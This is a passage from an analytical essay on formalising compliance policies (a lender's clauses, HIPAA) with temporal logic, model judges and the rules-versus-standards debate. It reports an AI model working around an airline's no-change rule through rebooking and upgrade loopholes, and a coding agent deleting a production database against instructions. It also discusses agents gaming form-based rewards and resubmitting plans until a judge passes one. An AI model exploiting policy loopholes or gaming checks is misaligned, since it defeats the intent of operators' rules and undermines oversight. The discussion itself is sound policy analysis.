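               G (seems_vulnerable(x) →
                    (G (not collects(x)) and F offers_specialist(x)))
```

This atom uses the competent-observer reading of "seems". It is true only at the first position where an observer who had read everything before that point would think customer x vulnerable. If it stayed true afterwards, the agent would have to keep repeating the offer until the trace ended.

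In the short trace from the first section, the customer says "It's been a bad few months" and the agent ends the call. The agent never requested payment or offered a specialist, so the verdict depends entirely on the judged atom. The formula returns "violated" if a reviewer thinks the customer seemed vulnerable, and "complied" otherwise. If the agent's last act had been to refer her to a specialist, the formula would return "complied" regardless of the reviewer's judgment, so no review would be needed.

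That will not save much work on C4, because in most calls the agent presumably asks for money and offers no specialist. The split saves more when the difficult term matters only after a rare event. C7 needs a judgment only when the agent waives a fee, so if that happens in 3 percent of conversations, reviewers can skip the other 97 percent.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use judged atoms (conditions decided by a person or model) in security rules. For example, a model might decide whether an email faithfully summarises a document. Its answer can only further restrict what the computed part of the rule allows.

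### The HIPAA clause on suspicious deaths

The fullest precedent, *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010), predates language-model agents. It translates all of HIPAA's requirements on transmitting health information into temporal logic. Of the 84 clauses, 58 permit a disclosure under some condition, seven forbid one unless some condition holds, and 19 are exceptions. A disclosure is lawful if at least one permission covers it and it breaks no prohibition.

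One permission lets a hospital alert the police to a death that it suspects resulted from a crime. The formula for it requires all of the following:

1. The sender is acting as an organisation that HIPAA covers, such as a hospital.
2. The recipient is acting as a law enforcement official.
3. The patient has died.
4. The information is protected health information.
5. The purpose is to report the death.
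6. The sender believes that the death may have resulted from a crime.

The sixth condition is an uninterpreted predicate, `believes-death-may-be-result-of-crime`. It applies to a particular sender and patient, but a person has to decide whether it is true.

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) then presented an algorithm to check such formulas against a hospital's records. The algorithm replaces the atoms that the log settles with their truth values, leaves the unknown ones in place, and simplifies the formula. "False and unknown" becomes false, "true or unknown" becomes true, and "true and unknown" stays unknown. People then have to decide whatever remains, which is called the residual policy.

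Suppose a hospital sends a dead patient's records to a journalist. The second condition is false, so this permission fails and nobody has to investigate what the hospital suspected. If the recipient was a police officer and the log settles the first four conditions, the residual policy is

```
purpose was to report the death  and  sender suspected a crime
```

If the log shows that another of the 58 permissions applies, even this remainder disappears, because the hospital needs only one.

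### A residual policy that changes as the log grows

Garg and colleagues also discuss a rule about patients who ask for their own records. Someone in the records department must reply at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days. In their example, Alice asks for her medical record on day 3, and the log also has entries for days 1 and 7. The first audit leaves an obligation to answer her by day 33.

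Bob, who works in the records department, sends Alice a message on day 11. The second audit confirms his department, the recipient and the deadline, and leaves three questions about his reply:

- Does the message contain Alice's medical record?
- Was it infeasible to reply on day 3?
- Was it infeasible to reply on day 7?

"Feasible" is a standard, much like "reasonable", and the algorithm doesn't define it. But it gives the auditor specific questions about days 3 and 7 instead of a general one about whether the hospital took too long. It uses those days because they are the only earlier times in the log since the request. If someone later added an entry for day 5, the algorithm would include a question about that day too.

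Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes, that the residual policy agrees with the original one however the log grows, and that the residual policy contains only atoms the log left unknown. The proofs do not cover the auditor's answers. If she wrongly decides that a reply on day 3 was infeasible, the final verdict can be wrong even though every computed step was right. The conference version, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), reports that the algorithm ran fast enough for practical use on simulated hospital logs.

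Someone also has to decide what happens before the answers arrive. DeYoung and colleagues recommend assuming that the unknown conditions hold and auditing afterwards, because a doctor who had to wait for approval might treat a patient too late. The lender could make the opposite assumption for C4. Pausing collection for a day costs the lender little, so when a model judge is unsure, the agent could pause until a person has read the conversation.

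### How much of HIPAA a program can check

The formalisation contains 881 atoms, which Garg and colleagues sort as follows:

| Kind of atom | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 303 | 34% |
| Subjective, but a program could decide it after some design effort | 402 | 46% |
| Subjective, and left to people | 176 | 20% |

The paper calls an atom subjective if a person has to judge it, even when the answer is uncontroversial. For example, a program may not be able to tell whether a message in ordinary prose contains a patient's list of medications, but it could if the hospital used standard forms. The remaining 176 atoms include beliefs and professional judgments, which a program could not check even with standard forms.

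In the suspicious-death clause, three of the six atoms are subjective, presumably including the purpose and the belief, and design effort would deal with one of the three. Across the whole law, a program could fully check only one of the 84 clauses without design effort, because the other 83 all contain something subjective. With design effort, it could fully check 17 clauses and at least 80 percent of the atoms in 24 others.

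These shares are only a rough guide to the work that remains. Six unusually long clauses account for 222 of the 402 atoms that design effort would settle. Without those six, the share of atoms that a program could check falls from 80 to 72 percent. Also, some permissions may apply a thousand times a day and others almost never, and as Garg and colleagues point out, one would need real data to know which.

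Atoms also differ in how much work they take to check. DeYoung and colleagues estimate that 47 of the 84 clauses need little or no audit effort for each disclosure, while the other 37 need substantial work from medical or legal experts. The suspicious-death clause is in the second group because it depends on a belief, though a program can check most of its other conditions.

### Airline fees and workplace conduct

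A language model can now supply many of the answers that HIPAA's auditors would have had to give. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) tested this approach at IBM. A strong model first translated each policy into a logic program. For each query, a second model, which did not see the policy, filled in a structured form with the relevant facts, such as the weight of each bag. A solver then applied the rules to the form. The researchers compared this with giving a model the whole policy and asking for the answer.

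| Policy and models | Asking directly, best prompt | Extraction plus solver |
|---|---|---|
| Airline fees, three larger models | 7 to 38% correct | 94 to 100% |
| Airline fees, smallest model | 1% | 61% |
| Income tax, all four models | 0 to 10% | 31% |
| Workplace conduct, all four models | 95 to 96% | 93 to 97% |

The solver helped a great deal with airline fees because the facts are easy to extract and the calculation is long. Today's best models, none of which were tested, would presumably do much better when asked directly, so the gap may now be smaller.

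The workplace policy has rules such as "Do not work under the influence of drugs or alcohol." Once a model has decided that an employee in a story was under the influence, the solver has almost nothing left to compute. Nair and colleagues explain that when a policy depends on belief, the judgment has to be made during extraction. Accuracy hardly changed because the same model was still making the judgment, only now when it filled in the form instead of when it gave the answer. The lender can expect much the same from C4, whose logic is simple. Splitting the clause would make each verdict easier to inspect, but probably wouldn't make the model better at recognising vulnerable customers.

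In the tax results, all four models used the same logic program and scored exactly 31 percent, so most of the errors probably came from the formal part, the program, and not from the facts that the models extracted. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations had known gaps.

The solver also found two or three possible answers for 94 of the 300 airline queries, because the rules could be applied in more than one way. For instance, either of two bags could be the free one. The researchers added an instruction to choose the cheapest answer. A model that answers directly also has to choose, but people may not notice that it did.

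### Several judged atoms in one formula

If "seems vulnerable" is too broad to judge reliably, the lender can divide it into narrower questions. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a system from the company Plurai that does this automatically. It begins with the whole policy as a single question for a small model. When the small model gets examples wrong, a stronger model rewords the question, splits it, or moves part of it into ordinary code. Each resulting question includes the definitions and exceptions it needs, because the small model answers it without seeing the full policy.

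Mazza and Levi compared several methods on four policy-checking tasks, and the system had the highest average accuracy. Its verdicts also barely changed between runs, whereas large reasoning models reversed a substantial share of theirs. Narrow questions may not be the only reason for this stability, because the small models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers chose partly to keep answers stable. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, as the judge in PROBE showed.

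Dividing a question creates more chances for error. Suppose the lender counts a customer as seeming vulnerable only if three things are true: she has mentioned a serious problem, it affects how she can deal with the debt, and nobody is already handling it for her. If a judge is right about each atom 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three right 86 percent of the time:

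```
0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857
```

Not every error changes the verdict. For example, if two of the three atoms are really false, one mistake still leaves a false atom, so the formula correctly classifies the customer as not vulnerable.

| Atoms that are really true | Chance that the combined answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| All three | 14.3% |
| Two | 4.5% |
| One | 0.2% |
| None | 0.01% |

The formula therefore misses about one in seven of the vulnerable customers C4 is meant to protect, but raises few false alarms about anyone else. Joining the atoms with "or" would instead produce few misses and more false alarms. The formula would miss 5 percent of vulnerable customers if the judge's errors always involved the same customers, and 15 percent if the errors never coincided.

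If errors are independent, each of the three narrow answers would have to be right about 98.3 percent of the time to match a judge that answers the broad question correctly 95 percent of the time for these customers. Splitting the question is worthwhile if the narrow questions are that much easier. Even if they aren't, it can be worthwhile when the lender particularly wants to know which answer led to a bad verdict.

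### Is a formula with a judge inside it an encoding?

Arguably, the formula for C4 does encode the clause. It specifies in advance when someone has to make a judgment and what follows from that judgment. If two reviewers agree on when a customer first seemed vulnerable, they must also agree on whether the agent complied. Courts do something similar when they ask a jury a specific question and then apply the law to its answer. The lender can measure the human or model judge's errors on that one question, or replace the judge, without rewriting anything else.

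The main objection is that the verdict on a single trace can change with the judge. One reviewer may hear distress in "It's been a bad few months" where another hears small talk, so they would disagree about whether the call violates C4. If the judge is a model, the policy also changes whenever the lender upgrades the model, even if the text of C4 stays the same.

The lender can also write any clause in this form. The formula for C6, `G (agent_message → acceptable_tone)`, is valid and has one judged atom, but it adds nothing to the clause except that the test applies to every message.

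The objection holds for the judged atom, but the argument for encoding holds for the rest of the formula. In C4, the lender has encoded how the agent must respond to a vulnerable customer, but not how to recognise one. The formula is still useful, because an agent can recognise a vulnerable customer and keep demanding money, and any competent judge would allow the formula to catch this. In C6, almost all the difficulty is inside the atom, so the formula achieves very little.

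A verdict that depends on a judged atom should therefore be reported with the name of its judge. The lender knows only that the agent "complied, according to this model, which misses 20 percent of vulnerable customers", which is a much weaker claim than "complied". LEANGUARD's proof about consent records had a similar limit.

### Sorting policies by definition and enforcement

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, offers a scheme for choosing how to enforce a policy. One scale runs from strict definitions to fuzzy ones. The other runs from soft enforcement, which relies on a model and can fail unpredictably, to hard enforcement, which is deterministic and often comes with guarantees. These are some of the worked examples:

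| Policy | Definition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Block a list of forbidden words | Strict | Hard |
| Remove names and Social Security numbers, by pattern matching | Strict | Hard |
| Prevent hateful speech, with a trained classifier | Fuzzy | Soft |
| Prevent sycophancy, by adjusting the model as it runs | Fuzzy | Soft |

Baracaldo accepts soft enforcement for a policy like the one on sycophancy, because nothing better exists, but using it for a strict policy is a mistake. Baracaldo calls it "Pretty Please" enforcement when someone writes a rule into a prompt and hopes that the model obeys. In one example, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything, though ordinary access control could have stopped it.

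Under this scheme, C1 and C2 call for hard enforcement, while C6 mostly has to rely on soft enforcement. C4 doesn't fit entirely in either category, because its condition is fuzzy but its response is strict. With a judged atom, the lender can enforce the two parts differently. A judge might not identify every vulnerable customer, but once it had identified one, a monitor could reliably block payment requests.

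The two scales don't cover everything that makes a clause hard to check. The bereavement test for C4 was strict but useless without the date of death, and checking C8 would require several traces even if someone defined "like circumstances" strictly. The scheme is most useful after the lender has confirmed that the necessary facts are in the record.

### Checking the steps of a judgment

A program that can't make a judgment can still check whether someone followed the proper steps. Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose this in *Closing the Loop* for legal arguments written by a language model. One of their examples is a five-factor test in US constitutional law for whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it. The factors include whether the activity is economic and whether Congress recorded findings about its effects.

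In Heydari and Leowald's design, the model has to mark each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral and give a written reason. A small checking program rejects the argument if a factor is missing or out of order, or if an answer conflicts with an earlier stage of the analysis. They acknowledge that the program can guarantee that the model addressed whether an activity is economic, but not that its answer is correct. They haven't yet compared the design with other systems.

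The lender could do the same for C4 by requiring an assessment form before the agent asks for money:

```
C4, record:  for all x in Customers:
               ((not collects(x)) W assessed(x))
               and  G (concern(x) → F escalated(x))
```

`assessed(x)` is true when the agent files a form with an entry for each of the FCA's four drivers of vulnerability. Each entry must give a reason and quote any of the customer's words it relies on. `concern(x)` is true when a form marks any driver as a concern, and `escalated(x)` is true when the agent passes the case to a person. A program can compute all three, so the formula contains no judged atom. The program can also check that the quoted words appear in the trace.

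The form makes a bad judgment easier to find. A supervisor who sees "It's been a bad few months" next to "no sign of a difficult life event" can spot the problem without reading the whole conversation. The form may also make the agent consider something it would otherwise have overlooked.

But an agent can satisfy the formula without considering anything, by entering "no concerns" four times for every customer. The program can check that a quotation is genuine, but not that it is relevant. As with C7, the written reasons may also leave out what led to the decision. People can fill in forms without thinking too, and a reviewer with 200 cases to finish in an afternoon may paste the same sentence into all of them.

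Training could make this worse. Heydari and Leowald want to use their checking program's verdicts as a training reward, and argue that a model can't game the reward because the program never certifies an invalid step. Their argument is fairly convincing for a filing deadline, where the program checks the result itself. For a judgment such as whether a customer is vulnerable, the program certifies only that the form is complete and consistent, so training would reward complete, consistent forms whether or not the agent had paid attention to the customer.

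The lender can test whether the agent's form entries depend on what the customer said by running pairs of simulated conversations that differ in one fact. If the customer mentions in only one of them that her husband died last month, the entry for life events should differ between the two. An agent that writes "no concerns" both times has filled in the form without using what she said.

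## Whether to rewrite standards as fixed rules

With a judged atom or an assessment form, the standard stays in the policy and someone still has to apply it. The lender could instead replace the standard with a fixed rule. The three-day version of C3 was a poor substitute for "reasonable effort", but a more careful rewrite might do better. Some researchers think an agent's instructions should contain as little unclear wording as possible.

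### Unclear wording as a defect

Many software projects include a file of written instructions for coding agents. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a program that turns such a file into automatic checks and blocks actions that fail them. If an instruction is unclear, the program takes the strict reading. For example, a human reader might think "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing JavaScript packages) applies to only part of the project, but the program blocks three rival tools everywhere.

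Sharma accepts that this will block some legitimate actions and thinks the blocks are useful. A developer who runs into one has to either accept the strict reading or write the exception into the file, so the instructions become more precise over time. On this view, ambiguity is a defect. The lender could treat C1 this way by blocking a second disclosure of the balance until the agent verifies the customer again. If that annoyed customers, someone would have to decide whether one verification is enough.

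Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 programming tasks from 12 projects. With it, 88.3 percent of the agent's final changes broke none of the checks, compared with 67.0 percent when the agent only had the file to read and 50.3 percent when a second model criticised its work. Some of this gain is automatic, because the agent got feedback from the same checks that scored it. The agent also solved slightly more tasks (57.3 percent, against 53.0 and 52.3), so the blocking didn't hinder its work. People examined 384 violations that the checks had reported in the projects' existing code and found that only 82.8 percent were real.

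Strict reading works for "Use pnpm" because the instruction is ambiguous between a few readings, one of which is the strictest. C3 has no strictest reading, except perhaps that the agent must keep trying forever and never close the account. For such clauses, ContextCov uses a model judge instead of a strict reading. The judge handles design principles that depend on what the code is for, and it can only issue warnings. Judge-based checks made up 93 of the 788 checks in the test, even though a model had written the instruction files largely from settings and documents that already contained many definite rules.

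### Words left open on purpose

By contrast, Wiles (2026) says in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that "reasonable", "good faith" and "material" resist formalisation "because they are supposed to". They leave room for context and for changing social norms. The paper presents a program for expressing obligations and permissions as code, but Wiles wants to formalise only the law that can be formalised and should be executable. He gives tax, financial regulation, data protection and the operation of machines as promising areas.

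That list is a little too simple, because a single clause often mixes fixed rules with standards. The mortgage rule on contacting borrowers, a financial regulation, combines a 36-day deadline with "good faith efforts". The lender therefore has to decide term by term whether to write a fixed rule.

The lender also has to decide whether the drafters left a term vague to allow flexibility or because they were in a hurry. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a good test task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The lender could apply the same test to its policy by having two supervisors separately judge 100 past closures. If they agree on nearly all of them, "reasonable effort" is causing little trouble, and the main reason to rewrite it would be cost. If they often disagree, the lender should ask why. One supervisor may think that emails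 count as efforts while the other thinks that only calls do, and a sentence in the policy would fix that. But if they agree on what counts and give different weight to the customer's potential loss, a fixed rule would only choose one supervisor's weighting over the other's.

Rewriting a clause as a fixed rule doesn't guarantee a correct check. In January 2024, Wiles had GPT-4 translate four legal statements into code, and three of the translations ran without errors but expressed the wrong rule. One statement required a satellite to be more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it would have calculated a distance of zero for a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station. Current models would probably do better, but Wiles had accepted all three translations as correct and found the errors only while preparing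 the paper.

### Kaplow's cost argument

Even if a standard is working reasonably well, a fixed rule might take less work overall. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, argues that a rule takes more work to write, because someone has to investigate and decide everything beforehand, but less to apply. The lender writes the rule once and saves work in every case it covers, so a fixed rule is worth writing when the same situation keeps coming up. Standards do better when situations vary so much that each one is rare. Kaplow's example is the disposal of hazardous substances. Thousands of dry cleaners use the same fluids, so it would be wasteful for each to study the effects, but a rule may not be worth writing for a chemical that hardly anyone uses.

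Here is the argument with invented figures. A fixed rule for closing accounts takes 40 hours to write and 1 minute to apply. A standard takes 2 hours to write and 10 minutes to apply. For n closures, the costs in minutes are

```
fixed rule:  2,400 +  n
standard:      120 + 10n

equal when  9n = 2,280,  so n ≈ 253
```

The fixed rule makes up for the extra time spent writing it after about 253 closures. Suppose instead that a model judge applies the standard, and running it and checking a sample of its verdicts takes the equivalent of 1.5 minutes a case. The rule then saves only half a minute per case, so the lender needs 4,560 closures to make up for the extra writing time.

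| Closures | Fixed rule | Standard applied by people | Standard applied by a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 hours | 19 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 57 hours | 169 hours | 27 hours |
| 10,000 | 207 hours | 1,669 hours | 252 hours |

If the judge took less than a minute of staff time per closure, the fixed rule would never save enough time to make up for writing it. But models can also reduce the time needed to write rules. If a model drafted the rule and the staff needed only 10 hours to check it, the rule would start saving time overall after 960 closures instead of 4,560.

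For fixed rules to save time, the cases also have to be alike. Suppose the lender has 5,000 closures of 50 different kinds, and each kind needs its own rule, which takes 40 hours to write. Writing and applying the rules would take about 2,080 hours, while people could apply the standard to all 5,000 closures in about 835. If one rule covered every closure, writing and applying it would take only 123 hours.

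Kaplow warns against counting only the disputes. Few people may complain about a closure, but the agent has to apply the clause to every closure, and each counts towards the 253.

### Errors, gaming and fair warning

The calculation assumes that the fixed rule and the standard give equally good results. If a wrong result takes an hour to correct, one extra error in every 120 cases cancels the half-minute per case that the rule saves over the model judge. The rule saves nine minutes per case over people, so it would take 15 extra errors per 100 cases to cancel that saving. An hour is probably too low for a wrongly closed account, because the customer could lose far more than that.

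A fixed rule can produce fewer errors than a standard when reviewers have limited time. Kaplow points out that expecting a standard to be more accurate, because a reviewer can consider everything, assumes adjudicators with nearly unlimited time. In practice, tax codes are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if simply asked what a person should pay. Similarly, a reviewer with ten minutes per closure will check a few obvious things, and a good rule could easily cover more.

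Errors also change when agents learn the rule, as with the one-ring trick for C3. Kaplow notes that more specific tax law can be easier to evade. Agents may also find ways around a model judge, but not just by making a number go up.

On the other hand, a fixed rule makes clear in advance what is required. The agent can check a planned action against it, and the lender can tell customers that it will try at least three times before closing an account. A customer can hold the lender to that promise much more easily than to "a reasonable effort".

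A standard can give some warning too. In Kaplow's example, if everyone knows that a court will rely on a particular government study, a ban on "hazardous" substances works almost like a list. So if the lender lets its agent consult the judge before closing an account, C3 becomes fairly rule-like for the agent, though not for the customer, who still can't consult the judge. But the agent can then game C3 to some extent by resubmitting slightly different plans until one passes.

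### A loophole in an airline's policy

An agent may get around a fixed rule even without being trained against it. The airline policy in τ²-bench forbids changes to basic economy flights. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on it, the model found two ways to help customers without breaking the policy's wording. It could cancel the booking and make a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification, or it could upgrade the customer to a better cabin, which the policy allowed, and then change the flights because the ticket was no longer basic economy. In one case the simulated customer had lost a family member, and the model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking".

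The benchmark's correct answer was a refusal, so these runs lost marks. In *Demystifying evals*, Anthropic says that the model failed the test as written but found a better solution for the user. In its longer report on the model, it describes the behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. Both descriptions seem right, because the customer got what she needed, and the airline presumably sells basic economy fares cheaply because they can't be changed.

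A formal check on the wording would have passed both tricks. The first formula below follows the wording, and the second is stricter:

```
wording:   for all r in Bookings:
             G (changes_flights(r) → not basic_economy(r))
stricter:  for all r in BasicEconomyAtStart:
             G (not changes_flights(r))
```

The stricter formula catches the upgrade trick because it covers any booking that began as basic economy. But it also flags customers who upgraded in good faith and later had to change their tickets. It misses the other trick because the new booking has a new number. A programmer could compare each passenger's trips before and after, but that would flag people who cancel one trip and buy an unrelated one.

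Anthropic advises companies to write policies precisely enough to close such loopholes, but the fix it reports used broader wording than the original. When the policy explained that the intent was to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. The new wording leaves the agent to recognise what counts as a path, so the clause became slightly more like a standard. This made it more effective, at least for a model that follows the intent of a policy once it is stated, but harder to check formally.

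Anthropic also corrected the benchmark, and Opus 4.5's score on the airline tasks rose from 70.1 to 87.8 percent. The corrections fixed other faults too, so the loopholes account for only part of the increase.

### A separate command for every case

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that technology will make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives, one for every possible scenario. A driver might see a speed limit calculated for the road, the rain and the time of day. The command would be as definite as a fixed rule and as well fitted to the facts as a standard. Before each closure, the lender's agent could ask a model what to do and get an answer such as "call once more after 6 p.m."

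Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* predicts that the same technology will favour standards. The main drawback of a standard is that people can't be sure how a court will apply it, and better prediction reduces that uncertainty. Both forecasts rely on a machine that predicts the right result in a particular case, but a micro-directive makes that result binding, whereas a court can still depart from a prediction about a standard.

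The first difficulty with micro-directives is that someone has to state the goal precisely. "Treat customers reasonably" is too vague because it doesn't define success. The lender might choose to minimise complaints, but customers who don't know about a closure rarely complain. The goal is then a proxy for reasonable treatment. It has the same problems as the three-day count, but they are harder to see because nobody reads the whole catalogue.

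Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, make the more basic objection that widespread micro-directives would replace law with management. An official who applies a general rule can point to it as a reason for the decision. If the command comes from patterns in data, they argue, the state is responsible for little more than having told people to obey the machine. The state also stops treating people as capable of running their own lives. Endicott and Yeung admit that general rules are somewhat arbitrary, since their lines could just as well be drawn elsewhere, and they accept personalised commands for limited purposes.

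Not all of this applies to a lender. The agent is a tool the lender is supposed to manage, and nobody loses any freedom if a model determines when the agent should call. The objection is stronger when applied to customers. If a customer asks why the lender gave up on her after two attempts but tried her neighbour five times, it is a poor answer to say that a model set the limits. Micro-directives would also make C8 harder to check, because the commands would differ a little for nearly every customer and someone would have to work out which differences were justified.

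### How AI developers have chosen

Anthropic faced the same choice in deciding how to guide its models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes guiding a model either by giving it clear rules and decision procedures or by cultivating good judgment and sound values that it can apply in context. Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules have advantages, such as making the model's behavior more transparent in advance, but it mostly chose judgment. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why Anthropic wants them to behave in certain ways, because they can only exercise good judgment in new situations if they can apply broad principles instead of following specific rules mechanically. The constitution keeps firm rules, called hard constraints, for a few high-stakes matters.

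In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and grouped the guidance under five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models are taking more consequential actions and need to understand people's intentions and values to act well when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance but still expects models to respect firm safety boundaries.

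OpenAI also recognises in the Spec that judgment can go too far. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases nobody anticipated, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The model should therefore raise its concerns and let the person decide. Mowshowitz also notes a new instruction not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, which seems to cover the airline tricks.

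Kaplow's argument explains part of this. A general-purpose model receives a wide variety of requests, and most particular situations are rare, so it makes sense to rely on principles. But the most dangerous requests are presumably rare too, so the argument doesn't explain the firm rules. A better explanation for those is that a single mistake on a dangerous request could be disastrous, and that a persistent user may find it harder to argue a model out of a firm rule than out of a judgment.

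The lender shouldn't simply copy these choices. Its agent repeats a few tasks thousands of times, so many more of its clauses will be worth writing as fixed rules. The lender also has to check what the agent did, and principles that help a model behave well may not help much in a program that reads the trace.

### Between a rule and a standard

The lender can also use a mixed form. Kaplow mentions that a law can give a partial list or state the criteria for a decision. Here are four ways to write C3:

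| Form | Version of C3 | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | Three attempts on three days count as a reasonable effort unless evidence shows otherwise | A reviewer, if someone challenges the result |
| Safe harbour | Discussing the closure with the customer always counts as a reasonable effort | A reviewer or judge, for all other closures |
| Listed factors | Consider the channels tried, the customer's likely loss and her past replies | A reviewer or judge, in every case |
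| Fixed rule with escalation | Close after three attempts on three days, but pass the case to a person if a number is disconnected or the balance exceeds $5,000 | A person, in the listed cases |

Regulation F's call limits are presumptions. Presumptions suit a lender that has a decent proxy and someone to hear challenges, but they protect customers poorly if nobody challenges the results. The customer whose number was disconnected may not know that her account is closed, and so may not challenge the closure.

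A safe harbour can't be overturned, so the lender has to choose it more carefully. Agents will tend to aim for it, especially after training. "Discussed the closure with the customer" is a good choice because an agent that aims for it will fulfil C3's purpose.

A list of factors leaves the most to the reviewer's judgment. Like the assessment form for C4, it makes a reviewer less likely to forget something, but it doesn't set how much weight each factor gets. It is most useful when supervisors disagree because they are considering different factors.

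The fixed rule with escalation is probably the best of the four options for a clause that applies often, because it keeps most of the time saved. If one closure in ten goes to a person for ten minutes, the average time per closure rises from 1 minute to 2, and the rule starts to save time overall compared with the human-applied standard after 285 closures instead of 253. However, a program has to recognise the cases to escalate. "Escalate if anything is unusual" would put a standard back into the rule, and a list of triggers will miss whatever its writers didn't foresee. Reviewers should therefore read a random sample of the closures the agent didn't escalate, as well as those it did.

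The lender could also begin with the standard and add rules as it learns. Courts do this when they set precedents, which Kaplow describes as partly converting a standard into a rule. After supervisors have handled 30 disconnected numbers in the same way, they can write that down as a rule. Kaplow is sceptical of waiting, because someone has to work out the rule eventually and nobody benefits from it until then. Waiting makes sense if it produces new information, but the lender may be able to get that sooner from its records. It could have two supervisors judge a few hundred past closures, then write rules only for the kinds that are common and on which the supervisors agree.
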